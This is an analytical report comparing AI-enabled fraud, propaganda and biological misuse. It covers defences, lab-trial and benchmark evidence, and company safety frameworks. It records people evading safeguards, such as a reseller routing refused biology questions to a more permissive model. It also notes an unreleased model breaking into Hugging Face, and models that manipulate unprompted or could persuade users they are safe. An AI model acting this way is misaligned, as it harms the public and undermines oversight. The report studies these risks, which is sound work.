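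The case for these controls rests more on how they work than on experiments with AI-written fraud, but the profit formula of Heiding and colleagues shows why they could matter. With the click rate from Braunschweig, the median rate of theft per click and a wage of $2.25, an automated attacker earns about $14 an hour more than in an ordinary job. If controls prevented half of the thefts, this advantage would fall to about $4. If they prevented three-quarters, the attacker would earn more in the ordinary job. Training that halved the number of clicks would cut profits just as much, but the attacker could recover those clicks by using a model that writes better, which would not help them get past a security key.

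### Which defences will survive better models?

| Defence | What it depends on | Likely effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI style, by eye or software | Differences between human and AI writing | Fails as the differences disappear |
| Watermarks and AI labels | Cooperation from whoever runs the model | Little change for honest users, little use against others |
| Refusals, classifiers and bans | A company that can see the requests | Better detection, but more capable open-weight models to switch to |
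| Filters that judge what an email asks for | Recognising a suspicious request | Uncertain, since both sides can use better models |
| Account takedowns | Signs that accounts are fake or coordinated | Harder, as personas become more varied |
| Provenance records | A signature on genuine material | Almost none |
| Login and payment controls | A check outside the conversation | Little, except where a scammer can coach the victim |

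Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be little help in identifying fraudulent messages, because honest people now use models to write their emails too.

The most durable defences protect people against theft much better than against propaganda. A reader can believe a false story without logging in or sending money, so there is no later step that a security key or a bank could block. Defenders against propaganda have to rely more on removing fake accounts and making sure people can find accurate reporting.

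## What is the evidence that language models help with biological misuse?

Language models now answer questions about practical virology far better than most experts. Yet in a large laboratory trial, beginners who could use models from mid-2025 were no more likely to finish the work than beginners who had only the internet. Newer models are more capable, but most of the evidence on them comes from exercises without a comparison group and from the records of one company, Anthropic.

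The concern is that a model could supply knowledge or skill that a would-be attacker lacks. It might help a beginner repeat what others have done, or help a trained team do something new that would otherwise require a rare specialist. Researchers have looked for this help in three ways. They test what models know, they run trials that compare people with and without a model on harmless tasks, and they look at what people have actually asked models to do. Only the trials measure uplift, but unlike the records of real use, they don't involve anyone who might be dangerous.

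### What models know

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods that could be used for good or harm but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the test's 279 questions depend on an image.

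Virologists who could search the web correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties. The score is low partly because test-takers had to pick out every correct statement from a list, so one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Images don't seem to explain the low score, since the experts did no better on the text-only questions (21.1%). OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, scored about 44%, and Bengio and colleagues report that it outperformed 94% of the experts.

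Scores have risen since then, though not dramatically. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks such results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 55% for Claude Opus 5, 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 59% for the slightly older Mythos 5. Differences of a few points mean little, since Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 when Anthropic used an older version of its testing software.

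A model that scores 58% gets about four in ten questions wrong, and a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong. Experts also write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask. And the test doesn't measure whether someone could physically carry out the advice. Anthropic has similar doubts about another of its automated biology tests, which it plans to drop because good scores may not mean that a model's designs would work.

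### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

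The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and a list of supplies that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people (5.2%) in the model group completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

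There were other signs of a small benefit. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to a language model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

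The chat records suggest part of the reason why models that beat virologists on a test didn't help more. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes about which DNA and supplies to use. As a result, people in the model group placed their first orders sooner but didn't get them right more often. Forty per cent of that group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

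### What the result can rule out

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect. On the three core tasks, the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6%, the models could have cut the success rate to below 2% or raised it to about 17%.

The trial therefore rules out the success rates people had expected. Hong and colleagues planned for 40.4% of the model group to finish, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27%. But the panel also predicted that 12% of the internet group would finish, which implies a 2.25-fold improvement, and the interval includes that. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work was, but they may have been right about how much a model helps.

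The trial was too small to settle whether access to a model helps, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if access had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The study was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and more limited in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so even the few who succeeded did not show that they could manage a whole project alone. But a determined person might practise for longer than eight weeks, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

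### Exercises with newer models and trained people

Trials of whether language models help people plan biological misuse on paper have given mixed results. Bengio and colleagues report that early trials found little or no effect, but that a 2025 trial by Anthropic found that a model helped substantially compared with the internet alone. Written plans are much easier to improve than laboratory work.

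More recent exercises have involved people with training. For its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an invented plant disease. Each team had a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models. The biologists on two teams specialized in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have produced their plans without the model.

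This suggests that a model can largely make up for a missing specialist, at least on paper. But with only five teams, one unusually good biologist could account for much of the result. Every team also used a model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed to the generalists' success.

Anthropic ran a larger exercise with Mythos 5.2 in the autumn. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's findings, quotes the graders' estimate that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports. The participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so this would be a more than sevenfold gain in speed, though it rests on the graders' opinion, not a measurement. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new or which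 details mattered.

### What scientists have asked Claude to do

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five biological cases, which it believes are the first any company has published. All involved working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It was worried because the same research could lead to a medicine or a weapon, and because the users had taken steps to hide who or where they were.

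In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a funding application. The application proposed that a military institute do research that would make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models. The service's developers later changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

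The second was a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how an animal virus adapts to new hosts. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which helped mainly with data analysis, planning and editing. Anthropic judged that the uplift was small.

The other three got more help. One person used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two worked on toxins, mostly with medical goals, and one of them told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports to a national research programme. Anthropic built its classifiers to stop beginners from making known weapons, so they were not meant to catch this kind of work.

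These cases show that scientists doing sensitive research want the best models and will evade controls to get them, but not that a model has brought anyone closer to a weapon. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

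The report describes no case of a beginner trying to make a weapon. But companies are selective about which cases they publish, as they are with influence operations, so this doesn't show that no beginner has tried.

### How developers classify their models

AI companies have added safeguards without proof that their models are dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help beginners make weapons, so it added classifiers that block dangerous biology requests and strengthened its protection against theft of the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year.

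Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team |
| What it helps them do | Make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Develop a new one without the rare expert they would otherwise need |
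| Judgment on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Not reached |
| Judgment on Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Strong safeguards remain on the public version | Not reached |

The higher threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert who has tested Anthropic's models has yet rated one as equal to a world-leading specialist.

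Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. He also asked what result would have led to the opposite decision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he had also objected that the company's new wording of the higher threshold considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts. Under that wording, a model could make existing experts much faster and still fall below the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* highlights how much the decision depends on exercises with people, which are slow to run and often small, as the five-team exercise was.

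Anthropic's safeguards have had gaps, and they have also blocked a lot of legitimate science. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced them. In August, the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, while still blocking work in virology and toxicology that could be misused, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

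### Why biological attacks are rare

Biological attacks were already rare before language models, partly because they are difficult and partly because few people want to kill at random on a large scale. Those who do can usually get a gun, a vehicle or a bomb, which work immediately and can be aimed at a chosen target. A disease is slow and hard to control, and it may spread to the attacker's own side. If attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone wants such a weapon, a model that makes one easier to build would not raise the risk of an attack much.

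The usual reply is that a few exceptions could be enough. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed, then attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995. Aum wanted a biological weapon, so lack of skill was an obstacle in at least one case. Some people may also choose other weapons because biological ones are so difficult, so a model could increase the number who try.

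A simple calculation combines these points. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *s* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For illustration, the table assumes that an attempt without a model succeeds 1% of the time. The other rows increase this rate by the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues and by that estimate's upper limit. Nobody knows whether uplift on harmless tasks would carry over to an attack.

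| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 2 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no model) | 2% | 18% |
| 1.4% (pooled estimate) | 3% | 25% |
| 2.6% (upper limit) | 5% | 41% |

With so few attempts, even the upper limit adds only about three percentage points. A rise from 2 to 20 attempts would matter much more, but no trial has measured whether models encourage people to try. Much of the argument over priorities also depends on how bad a single success would be.

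### Beginners or trained people?

Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly helps beginners or people who already have expertise. The case for worrying about beginners is that there are far more of them and they have the most to learn. If a model could replace years of training, vastly more people could carry out an attack.

So far, though, the evidence suggests that trained people benefit more from these models than beginners do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. The laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited help to people who lacked the ability to make weapons, but it was unsure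 how much the model might speed up those who already had expertise.

However, saving a specialist two weeks of reading may add little risk, because the specialist could have done the work anyway. A competent biologist who lacks one specialty is more worrying, and the crop exercise suggests that models can already fill some gaps of this kind. Governments may also need less help from models, because they can hire specialists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

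Which safeguards make sense depends on the user's expertise. A beginner's request for a known weapon is fairly easy to recognise, so a classifier can block it. A trained scientist can make a dangerous project look like ordinary research, and often it is ordinary research. Anthropic has concluded that classifiers can't tell the two apart and that it has to check who the user is. Its November 2026 release takes this approach. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This depends on the company's ability to tell an honest institution from a front, and the resellers in its own report had already evaded its checks on users' locations.

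## How do companies and governments rank these threats?

The leading AI companies test new models for dangerous biological abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model has them. They disagree about persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its main safety framework in 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation. Companies usually set no threshold for fraud, although it has the most documented victims. Some public bodies rank fraud and false information much higher than the companies do. These bodies often judge the harm people suffer now, while the companies judge the worst that could happen and what they can do about it.

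### What the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains rules the company set for itself, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

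| Framework | Biological misuse | Persuasion or manipulation | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High: the model helps a novice make a known threat. OpenAI must add safeguards before release. Critical: it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself. OpenAI must halt development until it has set adequate safeguards. | No threshold since April 2025 | No threshold |
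| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers, the top two matching High and Critical | A named risk with no tiers, which OpenAI prefers to monitor after release | No category |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A threshold that triggers a safety review before release | A threshold that triggers the same kind of review | No separate category |
| Anthropic | Two thresholds, with strong safeguards once a model may have reached the lower one | No threshold; usage rules, bans and investigations | No threshold; usage rules, bans and investigations |

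By contrast, Meta's February 2025 framework listed widespread economic damage from long, automated scam conversations among the catastrophic outcomes the company wanted to prevent.

OpenAI's entry may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework for two reasons, both related to hacking rather than persuasion. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

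### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), alongside hacking, autonomous AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI gave it four levels:

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release it |
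| High | Like someone who can change the direction of a whole country | Develop it, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interests | Stop developing it |

The last column applies to the risk remaining after OpenAI added safeguards, so a model with a High capability could still qualify for release.

This scale would have done little to stop fraud. OpenAI wrote that a Medium model would significantly help typical scammers and spear phishers, much like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, but it still allowed such a model to be released. The next level up required the ability to sway a nation, which left a huge gap between the two. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, but that result doesn't suggest it could have changed a country's direction.

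In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this framework with one that tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
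- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it after the initial event.

Persuasion risks, OpenAI wrote, "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not explain which criteria they fail. The evidence in earlier sections suggests roughly the following:

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Mass persuasion | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A novice makes a known pathogen | Propaganda swings an election or inflames a conflict | Scammers automate long conversations |
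| Measurable | Partly, through knowledge tests and harmless laboratory work | Partly, since experiments measure opinions but not wars or election results | Partly, since experiments measure clicks but seldom money |
| Severe | Yes, a single epidemic could be enough | Only through what people or governments do next | Only when added up over a very large number of victims |
| Net new | Yes, if the model replaces years of training | Arguably, if one person can hold millions of conversations | Arguably, for the same reason |
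| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, nobody can recall an epidemic | Disputed | Usually not, since others can stop a scam before it reaches more victims |

Persuasion most likely fails the severity criterion or the last one. It may still count as net new, because OpenAI treats a large fall in cost as new.

After the change, OpenAI relied on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and said it was supporting state laws on labelling where content comes from.

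The old category included tests of deception and social engineering, and part of it survives in the new framework's "Research Categories." These cover risks that OpenAI wants to study but that don't yet meet the five criteria. One of them, long-range autonomy, includes social engineering that a model carries out without human direction as part of an attack, but not scams that a person uses the model to run.

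### Was OpenAI right?

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions the day after the announcement. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more cautious. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its own usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

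Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* made the most detailed case against removing persuasion from the framework. He accepted that a company could reasonably leave out a harm that people can repair after it starts, but argued that people who have been persuaded may not want to repair anything. At the Critical level, he wrote, a model could convince its users that it wasn't dangerous. He also argued that such a framework should track risks long before they become problems, and noted that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category.

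Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the removal "seems right". In a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that he was somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive, but less about their ability to change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. Elsewhere in the post, he argued that a company that controls access to a model will probably notice small-scale biological or cyber misuse before anything larger happens, and can then withdraw the model. The same argument applies to persuasion.

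An AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that one practical reason for relying on usage rules is that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than a chemical or biological attack. It is ambivalent because the same ability can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into one.

The persuasion experiments described earlier partly support Stein-Perlman, because none of the models came close to the Critical level. But they don't address Mowshowitz's point about preparation. OpenAI had just created a category for risks not yet ready for a threshold, and had put nuclear weapons in it. Giving persuasion the same status would have committed the company to developing better tests without delaying any release. Leaving persuasion out of that category is harder to defend than dropping its threshold.

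### Why fraud falls below the bar

OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets the financial threshold at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, the $893 million of AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach it. The FBI's total for all online crime that year is only about a tenth of $200 billion, and even the Consumer Federation of America's much higher estimate falls short.

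The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold, but fraud is still unlikely to meet it. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. It would take 40 thefts the size of Arup's to reach $1 billion, and each would be a separate incident. Most of the harm from fraud comes from many small losses, which a single-incident threshold does not cover.

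OpenAI's document mentions theft once, in its definition of loss of control, which includes an AI acting autonomously in ways that would amount to theft or extortion if a person did them. A model that stole money by itself could therefore fall into one of the named categories, but a gang that used the same model to steal the same amount would not.

OpenAI does act against fraud. It says its other safeguards cover harms below the framework's threshold, and its investigators have exposed many scam operations. But those investigations usually begin after a model is in use, and only the risks in the framework can require the company to hold back a release.

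A threshold for fraud might also have little practical effect. Models could write convincing phishing emails years ago, so they would already have crossed any useful threshold for that skill. A threshold for running an entire scam, from the first message to the final payment, would make more sense, because the gangs described earlier still leave the final stage to experienced people.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

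Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale.

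This definition is demanding. A chatbot that moves opinions on a minor policy by 10 points may change beliefs substantially, but the stakes are low. A romance scam has high stakes for the victim, but the loss of one person's savings is not harm on a severe scale. The obvious candidates are a model that could swing elections, or one that could persuade huge numbers of people to forgo medical treatment or make ruinous investments.

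Before publicly releasing a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, the company has to review a safety case, which is a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

The company tests manipulation on people. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said it had developed a new set of tests with human participants. The method that Google DeepMind (2026) described the following March works in three phases:

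1. Researchers recruit participants and measure their initial attitudes.
2. They randomly assign each person to a comparison without AI, to a model with explicit instructions to steer them, or to a model without such explicit instructions.
3. They measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on their views, ask about the experience and explain what the experiment was about.

The tests measure both how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity). Propensity matters because a model may manipulate people without being told to. Given the results of the petition experiments, it also makes sense to measure what people do as well as what they believe.

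It is hard to tell from such a result whether a model has reached the threshold. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to test whether a model is capable of it, so someone has to judge how a change in a harmless experiment would carry over to an election or a health crisis. Google DeepMind itself calls the threshold exploratory. It judged that Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model in November 2025, had not reached it.

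Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas to identify less extreme risks earlier. Mowshowitz wanted this kind of early warning from OpenAI, for persuasion in particular. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. That weakness matters especially for manipulation, because its definition leaves so much to interpretation.

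### What Anthropic handles outside its framework

Anthropic's policy concentrates on chemical and biological weapons and on the risks of increasingly autonomous models, including models that could greatly speed up AI research. Fraud and influence operations fall under the company's usage rules, which prohibit both. A team looks for violations, bans accounts and publishes some of what it finds. The cases of fake dating profiles, North Korean workers and pro-Russian radio described earlier all came from this team's work.

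Anthropic adds its biology classifiers before it releases a model, but it often can't act against fraud until somebody misuses the model. A test before release might not have stopped the dating-app studio, but faster detection could have reduced the number of people it deceived.

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list three months earlier.

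Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the code that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version requires companies that sign it to consider large-scale manipulation, though it doesn't treat every harm to democracy as a required category.

OpenAI's response shows how much room the EU code leaves companies in handling manipulation. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its public summary for the code, defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations and election interference. The framework sets out three tiers for biology, hacking and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do, but gives manipulation a single paragraph and no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may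 work better than testing beforehand. When it published the document, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

A company can list manipulation as a risk without treating it the way it treats biological misuse. Laws and codes can make companies discuss a risk, but setting a threshold also requires a test that people trust, and nobody has yet shown which result in a persuasion experiment would predict serious real-world harm.

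### Two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, discusses criminal content, manipulation, hacking and biological weapons without ranking them. It is meant to inform governments and makes no policy recommendations. The evidence it describes differs by threat. Many scams have been documented, but there is no systematic data on them. Manipulation is not yet widespread. The concern about biology rests mainly on companies' inability to rule out that their models would help novices.

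Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, but one that waits for proof may act too late. The harm from waiting depends on the threat. A government can use what it learns from early scams to protect later victims, but it may not get that chance with the first engineered epidemic.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the study *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities and institutes in several countries. They identify crime and other misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns currently. They call for "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks because people know too little about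 what could trigger them.

Qiao and colleagues place biological misuse in two categories, so this does not rank fraud above biological weapons. They count access to dangerous knowledge as part of misuse, alongside fraud and hacking, and call this category pressing. They discuss the spread of dangerous biological capabilities under catastrophic risks, which they call uncertain.

Their evidence on present harm is also uneven. They cite a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It collects these from media reports, and the researchers acknowledge that the rise may partly reflect more news coverage. It will also miss most scams, because they never make the news.

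One of the study's examples of false information is a deepfake video claiming, during Ireland's 2025 presidential election, that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after people reported it, and Connolly won. The video was an attempt to mislead voters, but it is weak evidence for the "substantial actual harm" that the study attributes to this category.

### Ranking different things

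The rankings differ largely because they measure different things. Fraud ranks first by known harm to people today. Influence operations are also common, but most of those exposed reached few people, and the published biological cases include no attack. Biology ranks first when threats are compared by their worst plausible case. OpenAI warns that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions.

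A company also has to consider what it can control. It can block many dangerous biology requests but not every request for a friendly message, and it doesn't decide which posts a social media platform promotes. When OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, it was partly making a claim about who can solve the problem rather than how serious it is.

Qiao and colleagues separate some of these questions by judging each situation on its urgency and its potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it. They recommend a different response to each combination:

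| | Limited, repairable consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Less urgent** | Routine checks and periodic reviews | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| **More urgent** | Rapid action to contain the harm | Testing and safeguards before release |

Most individual scams belong in the bottom left of this table, and a model that could help someone start an epidemic belongs in the bottom right. The companies already treat the two roughly this way, banning scammers after a model's release and testing for biological risks beforehand. The World Internet Conference study and OpenAI's framework rank different threats highest, but they recommend similar treatment for these two.

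The main disagreement is over manipulation. If it changes opinions slowly and people can correct the damage, long-term monitoring is a reasonable response, as OpenAI believes. If it could become sudden and hard to reverse, as Mowshowitz fears, companies should test for it before release, as Google DeepMind does. The choice between monitoring and testing matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor how people use them. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, less than four months after dropping persuasion from its framework.

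## Should biological misuse come first?

Biological misuse should come first when a company decides whether a model is safe to release, because a single successful attack could do enormous, irreversible harm. It doesn't necessarily deserve the same priority in public budgets or research, because deception harms far more people today, and estimates of what AI adds to either threat are so uncertain that either could rank first under reasonable assumptions.

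### Six steps for judging marginal risk

The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues makes it easier to compare such different threats. It adapts threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it, such as spam filters and laws.
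4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In 2024 the researchers used these steps to grade one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. For phishing they graded Hazell's study of emails to members of Parliament, and for disinformation Musser's study of propaganda costs. For biology they graded a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether open-weight models would help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus. All three studies identified the threat clearly, but none showed that models had increased it.

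The first word in each cell below is the 2024 grade for that study. The rest is later evidence about the threat.

| Step | Phishing | Disinformation | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear. Scam workers have since described how they use models. | Clear. Companies have since exposed many operations. | Clear. Anthropic has since published five cases, all involving working scientists. |
| Existing risk | Partial. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to all online crime in 2025. | Partial. Most exposed operations reached few people. | Missing. Forecasters put a large human-caused outbreak at about 0.2% a year. |
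| Existing defences | Missing. One university's filter flagged 1 of 3,949 test emails. | Missing. Platforms remove fake accounts, with unknown effects on opinion. | Partial. About 94% of beginners failed in a laboratory trial that supplied the materials. |
| Marginal risk | Missing. Tailoring by small models multiplied clicks by about 1.5 to 2. The extra money stolen is unknown. | Missing. One propaganda site published more with AI and stayed as persuasive. The extra people misled are unknown. | Missing. Beginners with models were no more likely to finish, but the trial could not rule out a large benefit. |
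| Ease of defence | Partial. Login and payment controls work whoever wrote the message. | Partial. Labels on AI-written arguments barely reduce their effect. | Missing. Classifiers can block requests to commercial models but not to open-weight ones. |
| Assumptions | Missing. Profit estimates now state theirs, and vary widely with them. | Clear. The main dispute is whether demand limits the audience. | Missing. Forecasters now give numbers, but they disagree widely. |

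The fourth row has improved the most. In 2024 it was empty for all three threats, and each now has at least one experiment with a comparison group. But the experiments measure clicks, beliefs and laboratory tasks rather than stolen money, lost elections and deaths. And most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

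### Why a phishing study did not show added risk

A reader asked the researchers how they could grade Hazell's study as no evidence of marginal risk when it seemed to show that models could greatly increase the number of tailored phishing emails. Kapoor replied that the study showed only that models could write the emails, not that the emails would get past spam filters and other defences, or that open models were more dangerous than closed ones, whose developers might also fail to spot an innocent-looking message.

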